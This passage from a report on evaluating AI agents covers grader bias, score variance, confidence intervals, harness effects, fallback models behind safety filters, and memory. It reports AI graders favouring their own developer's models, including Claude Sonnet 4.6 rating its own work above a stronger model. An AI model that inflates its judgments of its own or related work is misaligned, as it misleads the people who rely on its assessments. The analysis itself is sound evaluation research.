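The automated grader was better at ranking. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, and it placed both newer models well above the older ones, so it could help a developer see whether a new version has improved. But its scores are not comparable with human scores. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, which is higher than the 15.8% people gave Fable 5, even though people rated Fable 5 far above GPT-5.5. A tester who wants to estimate the automation rate should have people grade a sample of each new model's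 work, because a threshold that fits older models may be too lenient for newer ones.

### Graders that favour their own model family

A model grader may also overrate work by models from its own developer. High scores for those models don't prove this, because their work may be better. Testers need human verdicts on the same work to tell the difference.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison on ProfBench, their test of professional reports. They had experts judge reports by three models, OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, and then had many other models judge the same criteria. For each of the three report writers, they calculated

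bias = average of (model grader's verdict − expert's verdict)

where 1 means "met" and 0 means "unmet". A grader's *bias index* is the largest of the three biases minus the smallest. If a grader scores o3 four percentage points too high and Grok 4 one point too low, with R1 in between, its index is five points. A grader that is equally lenient to all three has an index of zero, so the index measures favouritism and not general leniency.

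The human verdicts are a solid reference, because experts who judged part of the set again agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912. Wang and colleagues rank the model graders by their agreement with experts, measured by macro F1, minus the bias index. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 78.2%.

When graders reasoned for longer, they generally agreed more with the experts, but their bias also tended to increase, often in favour of o3. Some OpenAI models therefore graded best overall with low reasoning effort. A tester who checks only average agreement could choose a setting that makes comparisons between models less fair.

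On *FrontierFinance*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a grader and scored its own work at 84.0%, slightly higher than the work of the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Krumdick and colleagues reported significant self-evaluation bias and left Sonnet out of part of their analysis. Experts did not grade Sonnet's spreadsheets, so the size of the bias is unclear.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. One possible reason is that the grader favors work by models similar to itself. Another is that work close to the professional's standard is harder to judge, and human experts also agreed less with each other when a more capable model had done the work.

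The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a different developer than the agent. This is difficult when a ranking includes agents from every major developer, because any strong grader will then share a developer with some of them. Using different graders for different agents would avoid the conflict, but an agent with a stricter grader could score lower for that reason alone.

### Panels of different graders

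In a panel, models from several developers grade the same criterion, and the majority decides. If one of three graders favours models from its own family, its vote changes the result only when the other two disagree with each other. Harvey's legal test, described in the previous section, also uses three model graders, but it gives partial credit when only some of them mark every criterion as passed.

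A panel can also correct mistakes that one model makes every time, which repeated votes by that model cannot do. This works only if the graders make different mistakes. On RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and sometimes treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

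If three graders were each right on 95% of criteria and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right on 99.3%. Flawless work would then pass all twenty items of a rubric 86% of the time, compared with 36% with a single grader.

But the errors on RuVerBench were not independent. If overlap means the share of two graders' combined errors that both made, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 3% at an error rate of 5%. With an overlap of 16%, the majority would be wrong on 1.4% to 4.2% of criteria, depending on how often all three graders made the same mistake. Flawless work would then pass 43% to 76% of the time. A panel would still help, but less than if its graders' errors were independent, and it would cost about three times as much as a single grader of similar price.

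Graders on a panel can agree with each other and still be wrong. On LH-Bench, the test of website building described earlier, three model graders agreed moderately well with each other, but their agreement with a human expert was close to chance. The bathroom project carries the same risk, because all three graders may accept the picture if none of them can inspect the 3D model.

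## How much a score would change if the test were repeated

An agent's score will usually change when a test is repeated, even with a perfect grader, because the agent works differently each time. The repeat may also use different tasks, a different grader or a busier server. A score is more reliable if it changes less across such repeats.

### Where the variation comes from

A repeated test can give a different score because the mix of tasks changes, or because the agent performs differently on the same task from run to run. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this run-to-run variation on a larger scale. Six coding agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two settings, for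 a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the agent and setting, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart.

Small differences early in a run can change how it ends. In one case, the model's reasoning was identical in two runs for the first 93 tokens. Then one agent planned to search for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to check the source code in general. The first agent looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

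Grades can also vary when the same answer is graded again. The economics experiment *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had a model grade every answer ten times. For 83% of the answers, the highest and lowest grades were less than 1.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. Averaging the ten grades removes most of this variation, but not any consistent leniency.

The environment is the fourth source of variation. Websites change, simulated customers phrase things differently, and server load can change the rounding in a model's arithmetic. Partly because of these rounding differences, Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token.

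Repeating a test doesn't average out every error in the score. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that the wording of a task, the model's settings and the surrounding context shift scores systematically. If an awkward phrase in the office manager's request confuses one agent, a hundred runs with that phrase will repeat the error.

### Generalizability theory

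Lee Cronbach and other educational psychologists developed *generalizability theory* to work out how much each source contributes to the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean). If every agent attempts every task once and every grader marks every attempt, the method splits the variance into seven parts: one each for agents, tasks and graders, one for each of the three pairings, and one for whatever is left. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses this design for student writing, with two human and seven AI raters.

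If the purpose is to rank agents, the reliability of their average scores is

reliability = V(agent) / (V(agent) + V(agent × task)/tasks + V(agent × grader)/graders + V(rest)/(tasks × graders))

V(agent) is the variance in agents' overall skill, which the tester wants to measure. V(agent × task) is large if different agents do well on different tasks, and V(agent × grader) is large if graders favour different agents. The result ranges from 0, when the ranking is all noise, to 1.

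The denominator leaves out three of the seven parts because they don't affect a ranking. A hard task or a strict grader lowers every agent's score equally, as long as all the agents face the same tasks and graders. Artificial Analysis relies on this for AA-Briefcase, where three models share the grading but the same model always judges a given criterion. But checking whether an agent's true score is above 60% requires adding the three parts to the denominator, which makes an absolute score less reliable than a ranking.

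With one run per task, V(agent × task) includes random variation between runs. Repeating the runs makes it possible to separate that variation into its own term, divided by tasks × runs. The last term is then divided by tasks × runs × graders.

#### More tasks, more runs or more graders

Here are invented variances for a group of agents, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
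| Overall skill of the agents | 100 |
| Agents suited to different tasks | 600 |
| Luck of the run | 800 |
| Graders favouring different agents | 10 |
| Grading slips on single pieces of work | 200 |

With 20 tasks, one run and one grader, the error is 600/20 + 800/20 + 10 + 200/20 = 90, so the reliability is 100/(100 + 90) = 0.53. The tester has the resources to double only one of the number of tasks, the number of runs or the number of graders.

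| Design | Starting from 20 tasks | Starting from 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one grader | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Twice the tasks | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Twice the runs | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Twice the graders | 0.56 | 0.89 |

On the small test, adding tasks reduces the error in scores most. Forty tasks run once and twenty tasks run twice both take forty runs per agent, but the additional tasks also reduce the error that comes from agents being suited to different tasks. A tester may still prefer extra runs if each new task takes an expert several days to create.

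On the large test, adding a second grader reduces the error more than adding another 200 tasks. The error from tasks and runs is already small, so the grader's favouritism makes up more than half of the remaining error, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that favouritism.

#### Results from agent leaderboards

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, treating the harness as one source of variation. On nine benchmarks from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents and between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models alone, where an advantage that depends on the harness counts as error.

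Adding similar tasks to a benchmark would make its model rankings only slightly more reliable. Even infinitely many would raise reliability by at most 0.10, and on one web-browsing test only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks works better, because it averages out a model's advantage on any one of them. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

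These estimates are rough. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, a small sample for judging how much harnesses matter. Agents also rarely attempted the same task twice, so the analysis could not separate random variation between runs from other unexplained variation.

### At least one success, or success every time

Generalizability theory treats run-to-run variation as noise around an average. For the person using the agent, that variation is part of the agent's quality. Two measures describe it. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task on which each run independently succeeds with probability p:

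pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and a 24% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters when a program can pick out the run that worked, as with software repairs, and the second matters when nobody will check the answer.

An average of 75% over many tasks does not determine pass@5 or pass^5. Suppose an agent is certain to succeed on half the tasks and has a 50% chance on the others. Its average is 75%, but it passes all five runs on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ = 52% of tasks. An agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest also averages 75%, and its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 75%. Retrying would never help this second agent, but a user who learned which tasks it can do could rely on it completely for those tasks.

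Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of each task, of which c succeed:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The pass@k formula gives the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the pass^k formula gives the share that contain only successes. The tester then averages the results over tasks. With 7 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or about 8%.

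The shortcut of calculating 0.7⁵ gives 17%. Such estimates are too high on average, because overestimates of p raise p⁵ by more than underestimates lower it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* still uses the shortcut, because the other formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. It helps to check which estimator each report uses before comparing their figures.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks in five fields. The training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the field. But when each model had five or twenty tries at each task, the difference in the share of tasks solved at least once was too small to distinguish from chance. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already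 solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

### Evidence from repeated runs

AA-AnalystAgent's headline score is pass^5, the share of questions an agent answers correctly on all five attempts. Agents answer 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, and their answers are compared with stored ones. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, gives the same figure on its results page, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*.

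Astra has the highest pass^5 score but not the highest average, which is Inkling 2 Small's 71.3%. Astra's average must therefore be between 62.5% and 71.3%, so it succeeded in less than a quarter of its runs on the 30 questions it did not always get right. If it had a 71.3% chance of success on every question in the test, it would have answered only about 18% of the questions correctly five times in a row.

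An average score can mislead because it doesn't show how much a model's results vary between attempts. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 64% when the benchmark launched in August. Opus 5 solved 54% of the tasks on all five attempts. Gemini solved 81% at least once but only 41% on all five, so an analyst would have to recheck more of its answers.

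Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks, with five runs per task. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2 × share of runs that succeeded − 1)²

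A task that an agent passes in all five runs scores 1, four passes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A task it fails every time also scores 1, because the measure shows how predictable an agent is, regardless of how well it performs. The measure is somewhat generous with only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would score 0.2 on average, compared with close to 0 over many runs.

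Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than their overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because they failed the same tasks every time. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which would make their results vary more. Most models performed well when testers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when testers only reworded the request.

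The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and newer models have since replaced all the models it tested. On AA-AnalystAgent, the best pass^5 score rose from 54% in August to 62.5% in November. This suggests that consistency is now improving on that kind of work, although the rise is only seven tasks.

Consistency also depends on the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers 2,160 runs on each of four tasks, the consistency score was 0.86 overall but 0.73 on a task that involved estimating redshift, which is used to work out how far away galaxies are. Some runs never finished, and a ranking based only on finished runs can favour an agent that tends to crash on difficult attempts.

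### Confidence intervals for small task sets

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. If an agent passes 60% of its tasks in one run each, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives these intervals:

| Tasks | 95% interval for a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 500 | 56% to 64% |

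The same method gives 52% to 72% for Astra's 50 out of 80.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. This formula is unreliable for small tests. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, its standard error is zero, as if it could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

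Repeating the same tasks does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing an agent on only a few of them. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and averaged 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for performance on tasks of this kind is 7.3 points, because the agent attempted only 20 different tasks.

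#### Tasks that share files

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase belong to four projects, and tasks within a project share files. An agent that misreads a key spreadsheet may fail a dozen tasks for the same reason, even though it starts each one in a fresh run.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*:

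SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (score of task i − mean) × (score of task j − mean)

The sum runs over every pair of different tasks in the same group, counted in both orders. If an agent tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the interval gets wider. If the tasks in a group always had the same result, each group would count as a single task.

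If tasks come in groups of equal size m, and scores within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tasks. AA-Briefcase has about 23 tasks per project, so even a modest correlation of 0.1 would make the variance about three times as large. Its 91 tasks would then provide as much information as fewer than 30 independent ones. The actual correlation is unknown, and four projects are too few to estimate it well. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the textbook intervals also failed on grouped questions, and a Bayesian method that models the groups did better.

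### The difference that 100 tasks can detect

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks once, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the agents attempt different tasks and score around 50%, the difference must be about 20 points.

Giving both agents the same tasks lets the comparison detect smaller differences, because a hard task then lowers both scores. The detectable difference depends on how often only one agent succeeds. If that happens on 30 of the 100 tasks, the detectable difference falls to about 15 points. Five runs per task would lower it to about 11 points, assuming the invented variances from earlier and graders who favour neither agent. By this standard, the 13-point gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 80 tasks is near the smallest difference the test can detect, and the four-point gap between Opus 5 and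 the runner-up is well below it.

Much smaller differences are detectable if the question is only which agent does better on one fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a typical amount of noise, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of every task by each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A company that wants to know which agent will better repair its own software needs more evidence than this, because its bugs are not among the 500 tasks. With the invented variances, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 4 points on new tasks of the same kind.

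## What a score describes when the system has no lasting identity

An accountant who passes a professional exam is the same person who later does the work. She remembers last year's invoices when this year's arrive, and each job adds to a record that her next employer can check. Her exam result is a useful guide to her work partly because of this continuity.

An AI agent has little lasting identity. Perrier and Bennett explain in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that a model keeps nothing between calls. The harness therefore has to rebuild any lasting character from stored records. A company can also run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and one copy has no information about what another has done unless the harness passes it on.

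The name on a test report may also refer to a different system a month later. According to TAIRC's *Version Drift*, a newsletter essay on outdated evaluations, Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer dated versions for developers who want a model that doesn't change. Harnesses change too, so Koc and colleagues had to give release numbers, such as Claude Code 2.1.292, to identify what they had tested on ShellBench.

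Copying helps testers in one way, because one copy's score applies to every copy with the same configuration, apart from random variation between runs. An accountant's certificate, by contrast, is no evidence of a colleague's skill. Copies also share weaknesses, so if one tends to overlook duplicate invoices, the others probably do too.

### The configuration as the bearer of a score

Suppose the invoice agent scores 80% on a set of reconciliation tasks. That result depends on every part of its configuration, so a claim that names only the model is incomplete. TAIRC concludes that evaluators test a configuration.

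*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a tested system into two parts. Its "identity conditions" include its name, version and architecture, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Its "operational context" includes the settings, tools, computing budget and means of access. These are the background conditions in the conditional analysis of capability.

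TAIRC also counts the test set and the scoring method as part of the configuration. Keeping them separate from it is clearer, because a tester can regrade saved work after correcting a rubric but has to rerun the tasks for a new model version.

Researchers often want to know which of two models is better, regardless of the software around them. For this purpose, *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every model in one standard harness and a fixed environment. Companies could still improve their own harnesses, but testing those products would be a separate exercise.

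The paper lists many ways surrounding software can change a score. One provider's safety filter may reject a prompt that another accepts. One harness gives the model about 200 words of instructions, while another gives about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. When a conversation grows too long, one harness drops the oldest messages and another retrieves the relevant ones. If a model writes a tool request with a stray comma, a strict harness records a failure and a lenient one repairs the request.

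A standard harness removes these differences between models, but the scores still describe only how the models perform in that harness. This matters a great deal if some models suit the harness better than others, and little if a different harness would raise or lower every model's score by the same amount.

### The objection that no configuration recurs

Taken literally, the argument for configurations would mean that a score holds only for the exact conditions that produced it, so nobody could use it to predict anything. The date, the server load and the invoices will all be different next week, and Zhu and colleagues note that the same model can behave differently on different serving software.

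A tester can still state which changes the score should still apply after, and measure the effect of any that are in doubt. A driving licence similarly covers cars and roads other than those used in the driving test, but not lorries. The invoice score might cover any copy of the agent, on any day, with any folder of up to 500 English-language files. It would not cover a new model version until someone had rerun at least part of the test.

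TAIRC recommends keeping a frozen set of tasks for such reruns, along with a changing set that reflects new documents and new kinds of failure. The frozen set shows whether known behaviour has changed, but it must be large enough to detect changes of the size that matters. In TAIRC's example, a summarising system omits an important limitation in one run out of 100 before an update and in 40 out of 100 afterwards, which would be hard to miss. But on the previous section's assumptions, a rerun of 100 tasks can reliably detect only changes of about 15 points or more, so it could easily miss a fall from 80% to 75%. If a rerun of that size finds no significant change, that is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

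### An old name on a changed system

Claude Fable 5 shows why testers have to measure a change's effects separately for different kinds of work. Anthropic withdrew the model after its June 2026 launch and later re-released it under the same name with an added cybersecurity safety filter, which hands blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own tests.

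| Test | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: integrating software | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE: debugging from monitoring data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and law | 43.6% | 43.3% |

After the re-release, a consultancy could have kept relying on the June score, but a team that debugs servers could not. It therefore matters more to a buyer whether the change affected their kind of task than whether the re-release was "the same model". Mercor attributes the drop to the filter but does not report how many debugging tasks the filter diverted, so part of the drop may have another cause.

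This change was public, but a provider can also change a system without saying so. TAIRC cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differed substantially in mathematics, coding and other work. Outsiders can detect such a change by repeating a test, but they usually cannot tell whether it came from new training, a filter or hidden instructions.

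### The same model in different harnesses

On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, with 900 runs for each pairing. One pairing is missing because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not run in an unmodified Hermes. The table shows the pass rates of four models.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
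| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Mean of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

How much the harness appears to matter in the bottom row depends on which models are compared. Across all 12 models, whose scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%, Koc and colleagues calculate that the choice of model explains 95.7% of the variation between pairings and the choice of harness 0.4%. The remaining 4% comes from models suiting different harnesses and from random variation. Among the five strongest models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the harness's rises to 16.5%.

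The choice of harness can decide which of the leaders scores higher. Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but loses by 7.6 points in Claude Code, a swing of 11.9 points. That is roughly five times what random variation between runs would typically produce on these tasks. Using one standard harness would therefore give a clear winner, but which system won could depend on the harness chosen.

Only some models did better than usual in their own developer's harness. The three OpenAI models scored above their averages in OpenAI's Codex and below them in Anthropic's Claude Code. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than usual in Claude Code, while DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better. Koc and colleagues cannot say which feature of a harness makes the difference, because the instructions, tools and other software all change together.

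Harnesses also differ in cost and in how models work in them. An average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, models read 61% more file text and made 59% more tool calls than their own average.

The rubric can also affect how the harnesses rank. In eight of nine Codex runs on the task of choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it did not name its source files. That happened in just one of nine OpenClaw runs. When Koc and colleagues left out the criteria about sources and outdated information across the whole test, Codex rose from fourth place among the harnesses to first.

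A small harness effect on one test does not mean the effect will be small on another. In the version of Agents' Last Exam that Snorkel AI publishes, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passes 29.5% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. Snorkel AI also lists MBABench 2.0, which tests building financial models in spreadsheets. On that test, Astra scores 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

### A second model that answers some of the tasks

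Safety filters create a harder case, because the model named in the results may not have produced every answer. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable, a fallback model can answer it. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index when it tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, Claude Code noted the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A grader who read only the answer would not have known which model wrote it.

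Testers can count the fallback's answers, treat those tasks as failures, or leave them out. The choice made a large difference when Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran SRE Bench for its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The fallback took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The last row of this table follows from the published figures.

| Treatment of the 195 tasks | Passes | Score | What the score describes |
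|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answers | 60 of 262 | 22.9% | Fable 5.1 with its fallback models |
| Treat them as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% | Fable 5.1 for a customer with no fallback |
| Leave them out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% | Fable 5.1 on tasks it handled alone |

As with refusals, the 41.8% comes closest to measuring skill, provided the 67 tasks were not easier than the rest. A buyer needs whichever of the other two scores matches their set-up. The choice of score matters much less for work that rarely triggers the filters. When Vals AI treated tasks with fallback answers as failures, its overall index fell only from 67.9% to 66.9%.

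Agents' Last Exam has handled tasks involving a fallback model in more than one way. For Fable 5, the testers reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks the model completed alone, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. For Fable 5.2, the leaderboard left out nine tasks that involved a fallback. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI then compared that score, based on 113 tasks, with GPT-6.2 Astra's score on all 122, and reported that Astra led by 5.5 points when partial credit was counted.

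The different task sets probably did not determine which model scored higher in that comparison. OpenAI reports that the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which Snorkel AI lists at 73.1%, so the new score should be about 78%. Even if Astra had earned full marks on all nine missing tasks, its average on the other 113 would be only about 1.7 points lower, and it would still lead Fable 5.2 by almost four points. It is still unknown how well Fable 5.2 and its fallback would serve a customer on those nine tasks.

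### Critics and teams

A critic is an agent that reviews another agent's work and asks for changes. The Remote Labor Index used one in its latest tests, so those scores describe the combination of the worker, the critic and the rule for when to stop revising. Adding a critic can change which worker scores higher. For example, one worker might pass 50% of tasks alone and 65% with a critic, while another passes 62% alone and 64% with the same critic.

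To find out what a critic adds, the tester should compare the pair with a lone worker given the same total budget, since that worker could use the extra budget to check its own work or try again. The tester must also report what information the critic has. If the critic can read the rubric, the score describes an agent whose reviewer already has the answers, and the controller who receives the invoice memo will not have them.

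Suppose a team handles the haulage invoices. One agent extracts the figures, a second searches the emails, and a third writes the memo. The team gets a single score because the controller receives a single memo. The team's configuration includes the three agents and the rules for passing work between them.

The members' separate scores do not determine the team's score. If three agents each get their own part right 90% of the time, their failures are independent and any failure spoils the memo, the team will succeed 73% of the time (0.9³). It will do better if the writer catches the others' mistakes and worse if agents leave out information when they hand over their work. For example, the email reader might correctly find the new price of $35 but pass on only "price changed in spring". Two copies working at the same time may also each pay the same invoice. A grader can catch the double payment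 only by checking the company's records after the whole team has finished.

### Agents that carry memory

In a *fresh-start* test, the tester resets the agent's stored information before every task. In a *carried-over* test, the agent keeps its notes, saved procedures and other records from one task to the next. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of carried-over learning, describes the change with the formula

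(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the information stored in the harness, and e for the agent's latest experience. U is the procedure that updates the agent. In most current products θ does not change during use, so all the learning happens in s.

A fresh-start score suits an agent that a company uses for isolated jobs, while a carried-over score is a better guide to an assistant that works in the same office for a year. The difference between the two scores measures what memory contributes, provided everything else stays the same. It can be negative, because an agent that has saved the haulage firm's $35 price may wrongly apply it to another supplier.

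#### Order effects

If an agent keeps memories between tasks, its score depends on the order of the tasks. For example, an agent might pass 60% of haulage tasks and 60% of catering tasks when it starts with no memories. It might then pass 75% of catering tasks after doing haulage tasks, but only 50% of haulage tasks after doing catering tasks. A tester who tried only the first order would conclude that memory raises the score by 15 points, and one who tried only the second would conclude that it lowers the score by 10.

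Carried memory also makes the tasks dependent on one another. If the agent saves a wrong lesson after the third task, it may repeat the mistake in the next twenty. A sequence of 120 tasks is therefore only one observation of how the memory develops. To measure how much that development varies, the tester needs to run the tasks in several different orders, starting each run from a separate copy of the initial memory.

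#### Retesting after a session ends

An agent may seem to have learned something when it is only drawing on information in its current conversation, so a single test cannot establish that learning lasts. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later, after the session has closed. Reynolds proposes a "durable learning index" to measure whether a system retains what it was taught across sessions without outside support.

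The need for outside support counts against a claim about the model alone, but not against a claim about an agent whose harness includes a memory store, as long as customers get the same store. For the invoice agent, a tester could explain the new price in one session, close it, and set a related task in a new session, once with the store and once without. If the agent passed only with the store, that would show that the store preserved the information, not the model.

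Reynolds also proposes an index for whether a system keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change:

profile stability = (1 + average correlation) / 2

The correlations compare the system's scores across ten areas before and after each change. A system that loses half its marks in every area still has a correlation of 1, and therefore perfect profile stability, so a buyer would also want to see the scores themselves.

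### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* tests carried-over work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, for 89 professional roles. The 600 levels have 16,125 criteria in total, and an agent must meet every criterion at one level to unlock the next. Levels it doesn't reach count as failures.

One task concerns a company that uses an old version of a processor design. At the first level, the agent must list the later corrections that affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the corrections to the old design, get the result through a security review, and write a notice for customers. The simulated applications keep their records from one level to the next but are reset for a new task. The harness's own memory carries over from task to task.

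The researchers tested 17 configurations in the same order in two complete trials. In the first, an agent could submit its work once at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which rubric category it had failed and could revise its work once. The second trial's scores therefore describe an agent working with a reviewer who knows the rubric.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. Even with feedback, it completed all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks. Across all configurations, the median gain from the first trial to the second was 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, and its number of completed tasks rose from 8 to 23. One configuration did slightly worse. The trials were separate runs, so part of each change may be chance. Newer models have since replaced Opus 5 and Sonnet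 5.

Opus 5's pass rate in the second trial fell from 86% at the first level to 23% at the fifth, but this does not show that it failed to learn. An agent that fails one level also fails every later one, so the rate cannot rise. Of the tasks in which it reached a given level, Opus 5 passed 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These figures do not show that it learned either, because the tasks in which it reached the later levels may have been easier.

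The grader also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 96.9% of criteria, and the average level has about 27 of them. If its errors were independent, flawless work would pass an average level only 42% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since Opus 5 passed 79% of the first levels on a single submission.

The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial and OpenClaw 16.8%. On ShellBench, whose tasks do not build on each other, the two harnesses' averages were almost identical. The two tests also used different models and scoring rules, so this contrast does not show that Hermes has a better memory. The gap in the second trial was already about 18 points at the first level, where an early failure makes an agent fail all five levels.

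Isolating the effect of memory would require running the same tasks with the harness reset before each one. The researchers describe this comparison but did not run it. Their results show how well complete agents do on long sequences of work in one order, but not how much the agents gained from remembering earlier tasks.

### Do measures of identity say anything about ability?

Some researchers measure directly how well an agent keeps a stable identity. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define five metrics:

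| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | The share of newly started copies that describe themselves as their instructions specify |
| Continuity | The share of questions about earlier parts of a session that the agent answers correctly |
| Consistency | The share of pairs of reworded questions that get matching answers |
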